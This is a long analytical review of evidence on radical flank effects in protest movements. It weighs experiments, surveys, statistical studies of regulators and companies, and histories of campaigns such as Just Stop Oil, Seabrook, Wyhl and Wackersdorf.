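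The British study had 485 participants and concerned a university that was cutting the sustainable food at its events. The violent group harassed people who would not sign its petition, and its demonstration injured a security guard. Support for the peaceful group averaged 4.12 out of 7 when it appeared next to the violent group and 3.36 when it appeared next to another peaceful group (*d* = 0.50). Appearing next to a peaceful group did not significantly reduce support for the violent group (*d* = 0.19).

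The American study, with 455 participants, had nearly the opposite result. It described a campaign to ban fracking in a Utah county, in which the violent group vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed equipment at a drilling site. The contrast between the groups raised support for the peaceful one by a small, statistically insignificant amount (*d* = 0.16) and lowered support for the violent one considerably (*d* = 0.54). People sympathetic to environmental causes supported the peaceful group more when the other group was violent, and unsympathetic people did not, but the study could not establish a real difference between the two kinds of people.

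Dasch and colleagues suggest that the groups' history may partly explain the different results. The American article said that they had once been a single group and had split over tactics, while the British article did not mention this. If that is the reason, a public split may help the moderates less than never having been connected with the radicals. But the studies also differed in country, issue and type of violence, so this explanation is only a guess.

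Dasch and colleagues also report that both effects appear in both studies if the analysis adjusts for how much each participant supported the other group. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the adjustment could produce a gain for the moderates where there was none. The adjustment compares people who gave a violent group a certain rating with people who gave a peaceful group the same rating. Since violence greatly reduced support for the smaller group, people who still rate a violent group that highly are likely to be unusually fond of activists in general, and would rate the moderate group highly too.

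Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British study at Stanford with 127 American participants, using only the two versions in which the larger group was peaceful. Participants noticed when the smaller group was violent, but its violence made almost no difference to their support for the peaceful group (*d* = 0.03) or their identification with it (*d* = −0.04).

Kane's result, from a sample of 127, makes a true effect of 0.50 unlikely but does not rule out a small one. By my rough calculation, it is compatible with anything from about −0.3 to 0.4, which includes Simpson's 0.14. Kane also mentions that the participants were less conservative than Dasch's and that some may not have read the questions carefully. Kane had first planned to repeat the American study, and calculated that detecting its effect of 0.16 reliably would take 615 people in each group, compared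 with the roughly 150 that Dasch and colleagues had.

The French researchers also asked about a more moderate climate group, and found no evidence that reading about extreme protest increased support for it. Small samples cannot explain this result. If they divided the 8,001 participants about equally, each of the five groups had some 1,600 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.14 quite reliably. The flank effect may depend on the country, the kind of people who take part in online studies, or how violent the radicals are, since nobody in the French descriptions threw stones at employees, for example.

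| Experiment | Participants | Support for a separate moderate group | Support for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | 3,399 in six experiments | not tested | lower in five of six |
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | higher (*d* = 0.14) | no loss found |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | higher (*d* = 0.14) | no loss found |
| Dasch and colleagues, UK | 485 | higher (*d* = 0.50) | not tested |
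| Dasch and colleagues, US | 455 | no significant gain (*d* = 0.16) | not tested |
| Kane | 127 | no gain (*d* = 0.03) | not tested |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 | no gain found | lower |
| Nylund and colleagues, in Anthropocene Magazine | 178 and 511 | not tested | no loss found |

### How a protest can backfire and still help the moderates

Feinberg's and Simpson's results are compatible, although people cite Feinberg's experiments as proof that disruption backfires and Simpson's as proof that it works. Feinberg and colleagues measured support for the protesters and their cause, while Simpson and colleagues measured support for a different group that had not taken part in the protest. Someone who reads about activists throwing stones at cars can think worse of those activists and better of the people who only lobby, as Simpson's participants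 did.

The results on support for the cause itself are harder to reconcile. In Simpson and colleagues' study, extreme tactics did not affect participants' answers about actions such as eating less meat or their support for climate policies. Feinberg and colleagues found that support for the cause fell in five of six experiments. One possible reason for the difference is that Simpson's participants had all read about a respectable group with similar aims, which may have reminded them that the stone-throwers do not represent everyone who supports the cause. But the French participants were also asked about a moderate group, and their support for climate policies still fell.

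Radicals lost more support than moderates gained in all three studies. In Simpson's animal rights experiment, extreme tactics lowered support for the group using them by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderates by 0.24. In Dasch's British study, the smaller group's support was 1.5 points lower when it was violent, and the larger group's was 0.76 higher. In the American study, the smaller group's support was 1.6 points lower and the larger group's was 0.27 higher. Extreme tactics are therefore a poor choice for a movement that wants all its groups to be popular. They could still be worthwhile if only the moderates need public support, for instance because they run petitions and meet ministers.

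That calculation assumes that the radicals would otherwise have been a second moderate group, which is the comparison the experiments used. No participant in Simpson's or Dasch's experiments read about the moderates alone. The results therefore help answer whether an existing group should turn to extreme tactics, but they don't show whether a moderate group is better off with a radical flank than on its own.

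### Surveys around real protests

The main evidence for a flank effect outside the laboratory is the Just Stop Oil motorway study, later published in a journal as Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent between the two surveys, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund, which has helped pay for disruptive climate groups, translates this into 2.02 million new supporters. In the sample, the rise of 3.3 percentage points is about 47 people out of 1,415.

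The researchers had no comparison group, since anyone in Britain could have heard about the protest. The rise could therefore have come from COP27 or anything else that happened in those two weeks. The link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth is better evidence, but the researchers did not randomly assign who became more aware.

An earlier project, Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss*, covered Just Stop Oil's first wave of protests in spring 2022. YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people on 29 March, before any major protest, and again during and after the protests. The surveys found no loss of support for climate policies, according to Speaker Politics' *The Just Stop Oil protests*. People's stated likelihood of taking part in environmental activism changed, but chance alone would produce a change that large about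 one time in eleven.

In a poll reported in the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46 percent of Americans said that disruptive nonviolent actions reduced their support for efforts to address climate change, 40 percent said the actions made no difference and 13 percent said they increased it. Among Republicans, 69 percent reported a decrease. These answers may mostly express dislike of the protesters. People who already opposed climate policy had little support to withdraw. The British surveys, which asked about policies before and after the protests, did not find the drop that this poll would suggest.

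*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) followed British opinion over Just Stop Oil's whole campaign, from 2022 to 2025. Only 16 percent of the public viewed the group favourably; the figure was 33 percent among Labour voters and 4 percent among Conservatives. Concern about climate change stayed high, with 82 percent calling it an important issue. Berglund and colleagues conclude that surveys around real events support the flank effect only "to a very small extent".

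Support for the group's demand, a ban on new oil and gas licences in the North Sea, fell for a time. In May 2023, more people supported a ban than opposed it. By the end of July, 42 percent thought the government was right to issue new licences and 27 percent thought it was wrong. Most of the change came from Conservative voters. By February 2025, more people again supported a ban than opposed it.

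Berglund and colleagues attribute this dip to the government's arguments about energy security after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They doubt that Just Stop Oil caused it, partly because few people knew what the group wanted. In a survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83 percent had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Yet the government also used the group in its argument when the energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the Labour Party, which opposed new licences, the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Simpson's experiments left out this kind of deliberate linking, which may have helped turn Conservative voters against the ban even if the protests alone did not.

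The motorway study also found signs of polarisation, and research on the German media shows how this can happen. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) examined 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight German news outlets, four left-leaning and four right-leaning. They used a language model, checked against human readers, to rate how favourable each text was to Fridays for Future, the moderate youth climate movement. They then tested whether the ratings changed after coverage of Last Generation, a group known for unannounced road blockades and vandalism.

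In the comments at left-leaning outlets, the odds of a more favourable view of Fridays for Future rose by 7 percent for every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days. At right-leaning outlets, they fell by 5 percent. The protests thus seem to have made Fridays for Future look better by contrast to sympathetic readers and tainted it for hostile ones. In Simpson's experiments, Republicans and Democrats reacted alike, but they read a neutral description, whereas the German readers got their information from newspapers that had already taken sides.

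News articles at both kinds of outlet showed an odd kind of positive effect. Articles became less favourable to Fridays for Future after a month of heavy coverage of its own protests, but not after a month of heavy coverage of Last Generation. The radicals may have prevented some of the weariness that set in when reporters wrote about the moderates repeatedly, but they did not make the press like the moderates more.

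These effects did not last. Last Generation's appearance did not reliably change the longer trend in how articles or comments treated Fridays for Future. In comments at left-leaning outlets, support for Fridays for Future grew as coverage of either group accumulated, but about half as fast with coverage of Last Generation. Commenters are not typical of the public, and the researchers could not control what else was in the news. Still, this is some of the only evidence covering years instead of minutes or weeks, and it suggests that the contrast effect wears off.

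### From stated support to results

Most of these studies rely on what people say they would do, whereas Haines counted actual donations. Some researchers have begun to measure support that requires participants to give something up. The two experiments in *Do Words Matter* (2026), for example, do this for climate action, and vary both the activists' tactics and the tone of the news coverage.

Most of the groups in the experiments were also invented. Participants had never heard of Global Warming Warning, the moderate climate group in Simpson's experiment, so they could judge it only from the description. People already have opinions about Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, and one more news story may change those opinions less. Mayrhofer and colleagues note that studies with negative findings about disruptive climate protest have mostly used fictional groups, while studies of real groups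 have tended to find neutral or positive effects. They suggest that a first encounter provokes annoyance, which fades as people get used to the protests.

The causes studied are also similar. Nearly all the evidence on moderates comes from climate and animal campaigns, and in Britain at least, most people were already worried about the climate before anyone blocked a road. Social Change Lab also surveyed academics who study protest. Sixty-nine percent thought disruptive tactics could be effective for an issue with high public awareness and high support, such as climate change, but only 30 percent thought so for an issue with high awareness and low support, such as opposition to vaccines. The survey asked for opinions about whether a movement succeeds and did not measure a flank effect, but it is a reason for caution about applying the climate results to a cause that most people reject or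 have barely heard of.

None of the experiments or surveys measured how a company, regulator or legislator responds. Simpson and colleagues chose public support as their outcome because earlier research suggests that protesters first win over the public and that political change follows. But the bargaining mechanism can work without public support, and governments sometimes act without it. Just Stop Oil's popularity never recovered, yet the Labour government elected in 2024 adopted a ban on new North Sea licences. The previous government had cited the group's protests to justify tougher protest laws, although in a 2023 survey only 29 percent of people thought prison a suitable punishment for disruptive but nonviolent protest. Berglund and colleagues think it impossible to say whether any party would have taken a different position on the licences without the protests.

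## Statistical studies of companies, regulators and campaigns

Other researchers have studied what companies and regulators do when protest and quieter opposition occur together. They match records of hundreds of decisions, such as licence approvals and reactor cancellations, with newspaper reports of protests and look for patterns.

The main weakness of such studies is that activists choose their targets. Protesters may pick an electricity company because it is short of money and already has doubts about a reactor. If the company then cancels the reactor, the protest will look more effective than it was. Activists can also concentrate on projects that look certain to go ahead, which makes protest look less effective than it is. Researchers can adjust for observable factors such as a project's size and age, but not for what only the directors and the local activists knew.

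### Hydroelectric licences and regulatory discretion

In the United States, a hydroelectric plant needs a 30- to 50-year licence from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Under the Clean Water Act, the plant's state can hold up the licence by refusing to certify that the plant meets state water standards, and it can add its own conditions. Grandy and Hiatt collected all 778 licence applications from 1987 to 2019. FERC approved 88 percent of them, so the study mostly measures how long approval took. The average was 1,695 days, or more than four and a half years, and delay can cost a company a lot of money.

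The study counts environmental activists' formal objections filed with FERC as a moderate tactic, and protests about the same river, reported in a newspaper within the previous three years, as a radical one. Objectors typically asked FERC to protect the river in some way, while protesters generally wanted it to refuse the licence. Because the study counts ordinary demonstrations as radical, its results may not apply to blockades or sabotage.

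Grandy and Hiatt expected the effect of protest to depend on regulatory discretion, an agency's freedom to interpret and implement laws. An agency with wide discretion cannot blame the legislature for its decisions, so protesters who accuse it of serving the industry damage its reputation. This gives the agency a reason to settle with the moderates.

Where regulators have little discretion, the pressure falls on legislators instead. Legislators have less to fear from a small group of protesters, who make up little of their electorate, and can use the protests to discredit the moderates too. Grandy and Hiatt give the example of the American anti-abortion movement. When some of its members burned down clinics, politicians used the violence against the lawful groups as well.

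The study measures discretion with an index of 20 kinds of state law that protect private property, for instance by making agencies check whether a new rule would deprive owners of the use of their land. The more such laws a state has, and the stricter they are, the less discretion its agencies have. Grandy and Hiatt split the applications at the middle value of the index and estimated the effects separately for each group.

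| States | Objections | Protests | Extra effect of having both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High discretion | no significant effect | no significant effect | approval took 90 percent longer |
| Low discretion | slower approval | no significant effect | approval took 33 percent less time |

For an average application, this means about 1,526 more days in a high-discretion state and 560 fewer in a low-discretion one. When Grandy and Hiatt analysed all the states together, they found no significant effect of combining protest with formal objections, so the average alone would not have shown this difference between states.

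Selection could explain part of this, since protesters probably target the most damaging projects, which would take longer to license anyway. But that would make approval look slower in every state, so it cannot easily explain why licences came faster in low-discretion states. This reversal is the best reason to think the regulator's situation matters.

The low-discretion states may differ in other ways, however. For example, a state that passes many property laws may also have officials and voters who dislike protesters. Grandy and Hiatt adjusted for the party in power and for the environmental voting records of each state's members of Congress. They also measured discretion by the number of state agencies involved in licensing, which ranged from one to seven. More agencies mean less discretion for each and more opportunities to shift the blame. This measure produced the same pattern, which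 makes it less likely that the property-law results reflect some other difference between states.

The finding that approvals were faster in low-discretion states is the less secure of the two. The data have 5,885 entries, one per application per year, and objections and protests coincided in only about 1.8 percent of them, or roughly 106. If those 106 were spread evenly, only about 20 would be in the low-discretion states.

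The study also does not measure what the moderates got. Delays hurt the company, but the objectors may have wanted a fish ladder or more water in the river, and the analysis does not cover the conditions that FERC attached to its licences. In a further exploratory analysis, protests and objections together delayed licences less when the company had dealt early with the concerns of regulators and moderates, which fits the bargaining mechanism.

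### Does cancelling a reactor end the protests?

Whether a company should settle depends on how much of the campaign would stop if it did. *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism* (Piazza and Perretti, 2019) studies local protest after electricity companies cancelled or completed nuclear reactors. The data cover 237 planned American reactors, of which companies cancelled 108, and 341 anti-nuclear protests that the New York Times reported between 1960 and 1995.

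Piazza and Perretti compared protest over time in 2,025 counties within 100 miles of a planned reactor. Each cancellation within that distance was associated with 27 percent more anti-nuclear protest in the county, each completion with 14 percent less, and each new proposal with 18 percent more. They infer that a victory encourages activists and brings in recruits, while a defeat makes people give up. Some of the defeated activists seem to have moved to other causes, since protests on other subjects rose by about 2 percent for each completed reactor.

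If this is right, companies have a reason not to give in. In the earlier worked example, a firm that would have conceded to end a blockade refused once it expected the concession to bring new demands. But the extra protests after a cancellation could take place anywhere in the county and concern any reactor, so other companies may have borne much of the burden. A regulator or government responsible for the whole industry would bear more of it.

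Settling with moderates does not always end the conflict either. Pacific Gas & Electric, California's largest electricity company, won the Sierra Club's support for a plant at Diablo Canyon by promising not to build on a scenic stretch of coast, but getting the plant running still took a 20-year struggle.

The figures do not prove that cancellations caused more protest. Companies may have cancelled in places where opposition was already growing and would have kept growing anyway. Piazza and Perretti adjusted for earlier protests in the county, permanent differences between counties and the national level of protest. Their main model could not adjust for each year as well, but a simpler model that did so gave similar results.

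Another problem is that the New York Times may have missed protests far from New York. The study checked this against an archive of about 1,400 local newspapers and found that coverage of nuclear protest rose and fell at nearly the same times as the events in the Times. This suggests that the timing is right. It does not show that the Times covered the South or the Midwest as well as the Northeast, which matters because the study depends on comparing places. Finally, the study does not separate radical protests from moderate ones, so it is evidence about what follows a concession, not about a flank effect.

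### Why companies abandoned reactors

The same two researchers had earlier studied why companies cancelled some reactors and completed others. In *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement*, they argued that companies respond to disapproval of their whole industry even when nobody is criticising them in particular. If so, protesters who make nuclear power disreputable could also influence companies they have not targeted.

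Piazza's 2016 dissertation, *Firm Behavior and the Emergence of Activism in Stigmatized Industries*, includes this study and describes how the researchers tested the idea. They sorted about 5,700 New York Times articles on civilian nuclear power into positive, negative and neutral, and used the share of negative articles over the previous three years as their measure of stigma. They compared this measure with whether companies completed or cancelled 214 reactors between 1970 and 2000, leaving out reactors that courts or state governments had stopped.

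An increase of one standard deviation in stigma raised the odds of cancellation by about 13 percent on average. The increase ranged from 5 to 20 percent and was larger when the newspaper wrote less about nuclear power. *When Too Much Is Too Much*, Snoeren's summary for Bocconi University, says the effect became negative when coverage was heavy. The researchers attribute this to people getting used to repeated bad news, or overloaded by it, and no longer reacting. Companies for which nuclear plants were a larger part of the business were less likely to cancel.

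These results suggest that the content of coverage matters for protesters, and that more coverage may not help them. They also suggest that the companies most committed to the technology, which are the most worth persuading, are the hardest to persuade.

The study measures stigma with a single national figure for each year, the same for every company, so it can only compare years when the press was more hostile with years when it was less so. Any difference it finds could be due to something else that changed between those years. Piazza and Perretti adjusted for oil and coal prices, the period after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the number of recent protests in the state. They did not adjust for interest rates or forecasts of electricity demand, both of which affect whether a reactor is worth finishing.

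Construction costs are the most obvious rival explanation, but the researchers could estimate them for only 84 reactors, of which companies had cancelled just 10. The cancelled reactors were on average 8 percent more expensive than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Piazza concludes that costs are unlikely to change the findings. However, a rough calculation from the published averages shows that the data are consistent with cancelled reactors being anywhere from 11 percent cheaper to 27 percent more expensive. The estimates also came from a formula based on features such as a reactor's size and location, so they would not reflect cost overruns that had other causes.

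Another chapter of the dissertation, written with Dan Wang of Columbia University, examines which kinds of protest preceded reactor cancellations. It pairs each protest with every unfinished reactor within 100 miles, for a total of 1,169 pairs. Companies were more likely to cancel reactors that had at least one protest nearby, while a nearby nuclear accident made no clear difference. Cancellation was also more likely when the protest combined several tactics, and less likely when the protesters took up causes besides nuclear power.

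The finding about several tactics concerns the variety within a single event. It does not show that radical methods help moderate ones, because the researchers did not test whether one group's disruption helped another group's petition. The match between protests and reactors is also loose, because most protests took place in cities and very few at reactor sites.

Piazza and Wang acknowledge that the reactors that drew protests may have been more vulnerable than the rest. They tried to correct for this by first estimating each site's chance of attracting a protest, and the results held. This correction works well only if researchers know of a factor that affects where people protest but does not otherwise affect whether the company cancels. Such a factor is hard to think of for a reactor, because local opposition, shaky finances and a bad site would all attract protesters and also give the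 company reasons to withdraw.

### Oil companies, testimony and protest

Hiatt, Grandy and Lee (2015), in *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics*, tested directly whether protest makes a more conventional tactic work better on companies. They followed 748 American oil and gas companies from 1982 to 2010. The conventional tactic was climate activists' testimony at congressional hearings, none of which led to a law. The more radical tactic was protest against the company, as reported in newspapers.

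They looked at three ways companies responded. The first was pumping carbon dioxide into old wells to get more oil out, instead of steam, chemicals or other gases. The carbon dioxide then stays underground, and companies presented this as a way of fighting climate change, although it was less profitable than the alternatives. The second was joining climate associations, most of which set no standards for their members, and the third was issuing press releases about the climate.

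When activists' testimony increased by one standard deviation, companies were 75 percent more likely to choose carbon dioxide over other methods in the following year. Protest had no such effect, but an equivalent increase in protests made companies 3 percent more likely to join another climate association and 5 percent more likely to issue a press release. Companies seem to have changed how they worked in response to the threat of regulation, and to have responded to protest with publicity.

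Hiatt and colleagues predicted a positive flank effect, in which protest would strengthen the effect of testimony, but they found that protest weakened it. They estimate that testimony would have no effect on a company that faced about 17 protests in a year. They suggest that protest may distract managers from longer-term changes by pushing them to deal with the immediate threat to the company's image, but they had no data to test this. Protests, unlike testimony, were also followed by more corporate spending on lobbying.

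In their later paper on hydroelectric licences, Grandy and Hiatt describe the oil and gas study as showing that the combination of protest and testimony made companies less likely to concede to radicals and more likely to respond to moderates. The study's results support only the first half of that description. Companies responded less to protest when activists testified more, but they also responded less to testimony when protests increased. Anyone who cites the study as evidence of a positive flank effect has probably relied on the later description.

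Companies with more major accidents and more environmental complaints drew more protests, and they may also respond to any criticism with publicity because they have more to explain. Hiatt and colleagues adjusted for accidents and complaints, but not for everything else that draws protesters to a company. The figure for testimony, like the measure of stigma, is the same for every company in a given year, so other changes over time could explain part of its apparent effect.

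The change of practice was also a doubtful concession. Companies pump carbon dioxide into wells to extract oil that would otherwise stay in the ground, though some of the gas remains stored there. They could present this as meeting the activists' concerns while continuing their main business, but most climate activists would not have called it a victory.

Both this study and the hydroelectric one classify tactics, not groups. In the hydroelectric study, Grandy and Hiatt searched press releases and FERC's files and found no sign that those who filed objections also organised the protests. In the oil and gas study, the same organisation could have sent a witness to Congress and a crowd to a company's headquarters. The hydroelectric result is therefore closer to a test of whether one faction helps or harms another.

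### Bill McKibben and the climate debate

A radical campaign might fail to change its target's behaviour and still help moderates by changing what people discuss. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman looked for this effect in the campaign by the writer Bill McKibben and his organisation 350.org to get universities and other institutions to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. According to 3BL Media, only a handful of institutions pledged to do so, and the companies' share prices were unaffected.

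Schifeling and Hoffman analysed news coverage of climate change during the fossil fuel divestment campaign and found that ideas from the margins of the debate had become more mainstream. In the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, Hoffman gives the examples of cap-and-trade, a system of tradable pollution permits, and stranded assets, such as oil reserves that companies may never be able to sell. These ideas had seemed far-reaching, but looked less so next to a demand to sell all shares in fossil fuel companies. An article republished by Resilience adds that more radical campaigns, such as those that blamed capitalism, did less to shape the debate. A radical demand may therefore make a moderate one look more reasonable only if the two are close enough for people to compare them.

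This campaign's demand was radical, but asking a university to sell its shares is not a violent tactic. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical demands did not make a moderate group more popular. The two results concern different outcomes, and an idea can appear in more news stories without the groups that promote it becoming more popular.

It is uncertain whether McKibben caused the change. Financial analysts were writing about stranded assets before the divestment campaign began, and the campaign used their work. Cap-and-trade was already central to American climate politics in 2009, when the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill, so the campaign could at most have revived interest in it. Coverage may also have followed changes in energy prices or international negotiations. The researchers had no similar national debate without McKibben for comparison.

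### Armed groups and whole campaigns

Chenoweth and Schock made the largest comparison of entire movements. Using data on 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, they compared those that had an armed group fighting for a similar goal at the same time with those that had none. Most of the campaigns tried to overthrow a government or end foreign rule.

Armed groups did not make the nonviolent campaigns more likely to succeed. Chenoweth and Schock also found signs of indirect harm, because larger campaigns were more likely to win and those with armed flanks were smaller. But a brutal government could produce the same pattern, since it would drive some opponents to take up arms, frighten others into staying at home, and be harder to defeat whatever its opponents did. The comparison is still good evidence against the belief that a movement needs an armed wing, because a large benefit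 should be visible among so many campaigns. It is weaker evidence about blockades in democracies, where the protesters are unarmed and the police rarely shoot.

The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals, is closer to the technology cases. Rune Ellefsen, a Norwegian researcher, describes early gains followed by repression. Activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) in 1999 to close the company by pressuring the banks, insurers and suppliers it depended on. SHAC campaigned openly, while anonymous activists threatened people and damaged property. Several firms cut their ties with Huntingdon, which had to turn to the Bank of England for banking services.

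In 2005 Parliament made it a specific offence to harm an animal research organisation by unlawfully pressuring those who dealt with it. Courts in Britain and the United States sent leading members of SHAC to prison, and the group closed in 2014 while the laboratories were still running. The anonymous attacks probably made SHAC's open campaign more frightening to banks and insurers, but they also helped to justify the prosecutions. A study of the campaign would have recorded a success if the study ended in 2002 but a failure if it ended in 2014.

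Huntingdon was also in trouble before SHAC existed. In 1997 Channel 4 broadcast undercover film of Huntingdon staff mistreating dogs, and the company's share price fell sharply. That made it an attractive target, and some of its partners might have left without the threats. The repression is easier to attribute to the campaign, because the new offence was written for attacks on animal research. Grandy and Hiatt cite Ellefsen's work to warn that coordination between radicals and moderates can backfire.

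## The movement against nuclear power

The statistical studies mostly counted protests without identifying the groups behind them. Histories of particular reactors name the groups, so they can show what happened to the moderates after others became confrontational. But prices, elections and accidents were also changing during the protests, and each reactor has only one history, so the effect of the protests is hard to isolate. In the 1970s and 1980s, opponents of nuclear power in the United States, West Germany, France and Spain used methods that ranged from peaceful occupation to murder.

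### Seabrook

In 1976 the American government allowed Public Service Company of New Hampshire to build two reactors at Seabrook, close to crowded summer beaches, over the objections of local towns. Some opponents were already fighting the plant in licensing hearings and in court. Others founded the Clamshell Alliance, trained in nonviolence and walked onto the site. NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, written by a former Alliance staff member, reports that police arrested 18 people on 1 August 1976, ten times as many three weeks later, and 1,415 in the spring of 1977. Hundreds of those arrested in 1977 refused bail and stayed in National Guard armories for almost two weeks. Poster House's *Seabrook Occupation & Restoration* puts the cost to the state in the tens of thousands of dollars.

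At this point the litigants were the moderates and Clamshell was the radical flank. *Clamshell Alliance*, a 1977 article in the radical newspaper Fifth Estate, reports Clamshell's announcement that the time for fighting reactors in court was over. But Clamshell already had more militant critics. *Did Pacifists Block Militant Action?*, also in Fifth Estate, complains that Clamshell's lawyers had made a deal with the company's lawyers and kept the occupiers from touching the fence.

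Clamshell planned a bigger occupation for June 1978, but its members disagreed about whether to cut the fence around the site. Clamshell Alliance's *The Grapes of Rath*, a memoir by a local member who attended many of the meetings, says some wanted to cut it, either to reach the site or because they thought the damage trivial compared with the harm nuclear power did. Others considered cutting it violent or feared that the group would lose its credibility. State police had been spying on Clamshell, so the attorney general, Thomas Rath, knew about the dispute. He told the press that Clamshell could hold a lawful rally on the site if it called off the occupation.

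Rath's offer is a clear example of the bargaining mechanism. New Hampshire expected mass arrests to be expensive and to frighten the plant's investors, so it offered something to protesters who would settle for less. But it gave them only a weekend on the site, and construction continued.

Clamshell's delegates refused at first. Press reports of a coming invasion by "terrorists" then frightened the neighbours, some of whom had been threatened with retaliation if they let occupiers camp on their land. All but one of the landowners withdrew their permission. Clamshell had not yet cut any fences at Seabrook, so it lost its local base because people feared who might come. The memoir blames the press and the state for this, and also Clamshell itself, which had put its energy into the next occupation and neglected its neighbours.

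The delegates then accepted Rath's offer without properly consulting the members they represented. About 18,000 people came to the rally, the country's largest against nuclear power up to then, including many residents who would have stayed away from an illegal protest. The moderates had drawn a larger crowd, but many activists felt betrayed and Clamshell never recovered. According to the memoir, it would have broken up anyway.

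After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the dissidents proposed an occupation that involved cutting the fence. Clamshell did not approve it, so they formed the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which left Clamshell as the moderate faction. The coalition brought bolt cutters, grappling hooks and wooden shields to the site in October 1979 and again in May 1980, and police drove its members back instead of arresting them in large numbers. In NH Radical History's account, the state now looked better than the demonstrators. But the state also had a new governor. Meldrim Thomson, whose harshness had won sympathy for the earlier occupiers, had lost to Hugh Gallen, a centrist who had campaigned against higher electricity bills to pay for the plant.

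Clamshell did not take advantage of its contrast with the coalition. The Harvard Crimson's *Clamshell Coalition Agrees on Tactics* reports that in January 1980 Clamshell tried to heal the split by agreeing to support any protest without "violence against people". Many members took this as approval of the coalition's tactics. By May, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Antinuclear coalition set for fresh assault on Seabrook*, the organisers expected 57 groups to take part, and Gallen had declared a civil emergency before anyone arrived. The Texan women's groups had gained a hearing by showing politicians how they differed from the radicals, but Clamshell gave up that option to reunite the movement.

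The company cancelled one of the two reactors, then went bankrupt in 1988. The other reactor started up in 1990. Moderates were partly responsible for this outcome. In 1979 New Hampshire stopped the company from charging customers for a plant that was not yet running, which Clamshell's members and many others had lobbied for. The governor of Massachusetts, Michael Dukakis, later held up the operating licence by refusing to help plan an evacuation. The occupations had made Seabrook famous, which probably helped these campaigns, but Three Mile Island and rising bills would have produced some opposition without the occupations. There is little sign that the fence-cutting of 1979 and 1980 helped anyone, since construction then went on for most of a decade without mass protest.

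### West Germany, from Wyhl to Wackersdorf

Seabrook's occupiers had a precedent in Wyhl, a village on the Rhine where opponents stopped a reactor. Local winegrowers and farmers had collected signatures and gone to hearings before they occupied the site in February 1975. Police cleared the site, but tens of thousands of people returned within days, and the occupiers stayed for months. In 1977 a court withdrew the building permit on safety grounds. A higher court restored it in 1982, but the state government announced that it did not need the electricity yet, and the plant was never built.

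Disruption succeeded at Wyhl, but the case is poor evidence of a flank effect because largely the same people signed the petitions and occupied the site. French activists from across the river joined them. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995) describes the occupation as the German movement's breakthrough.

The movement split into clearer factions at Brokdorf, near Hamburg, late in 1976. The authorities wanted to avoid another Wyhl, so they fortified the site before protesters could reach it. Militant left-wing groups fought police at the fence, while the citizens' initiatives, local associations that relied mainly on lawful protest, distanced themselves from the fighting. In February 1977 the two groups held separate demonstrations on the same day. A month later protesters and police fought again at Grohnde, in Lower Saxony. The Grohnde reactor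 began operating in 1984 and Brokdorf in 1986, after courts had delayed Brokdorf for about four years because the industry had no plan for its waste.

The protesters at Wyhl arrived before there was much of a fence. Because of Wyhl, those at Brokdorf and Grohnde met barbed wire and large police forces. Karapin's *Protest Politics in Germany* draws attention to sequences of this kind. It traces protesters' strategies to their dealings with allies and opponents and does not treat the political setting as fixed. On this view, the violence at Brokdorf was partly a response to how the authorities had prepared, so we cannot treat it as a free choice and compare its effect with Wyhl's. The comparison therefore does not show that peaceful occupation works and violence fails.

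Gorleben, a village near the East German border, is the best German candidate for a positive flank effect. The nuclear industry wanted to reprocess and bury its waste there. In March 1979 local farmers drove their tractors to Hanover, the state capital, where about 100,000 people joined them. That same week, critical scientists from several countries debated the plan with its supporters at a hearing held by the state government. The Three Mile Island accident happened on the day the hearing opened. In May the state's Christian Democratic premier, Ernst Albrecht, who favoured nuclear power, dropped the reprocessing plant because he thought it was politically impossible.

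Albrecht had governed the state during the battle at Grohnde, and he had good reason to fear a longer one at Gorleben. If that fear influenced his decision, the militants of 1977 helped the farmers and scientists who campaigned in 1979. But the accident and the size of the march explain the decision at least as well, since both events came only weeks before it. The concession was also partial, because the industry continued to explore the salt beneath Gorleben as a place to bury waste, and Albrecht did not turn against reactors.

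The industry then chose Wackersdorf, in Bavaria, for its reprocessing plant. According to Koopmans and Duyvendak, the campaign against it was already growing in 1985 and brought out 80,000 people less than a month before the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. After Chernobyl, some German activists sabotaged electricity pylons and blockaded sites, but far more demonstrated lawfully. The Social Democrats, who had opposed Wackersdorf since 1984, resolved in the autumn to phase out nuclear power within ten years. Several state branches of the Free Democrats, a party in the federal government, came out against the plant, and President Richard von Weizsäcker, a Christian Democrat, expressed doubts about nuclear energy.

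The moderates therefore won powerful allies in a year when radicals were cutting down pylons. Any taint from the sabotage was too weak to put off the Social Democrats. It is harder to argue that the sabotage helped, since the party had taken its position on Wackersdorf two years earlier and Chernobyl explains the timing of the rest of its shift. In 1989 the industry gave up the half-built plant after arranging to reprocess its fuel more cheaply in France. The protests had delayed Wackersdorf and raised its cost, so they contributed to the French price advantage.

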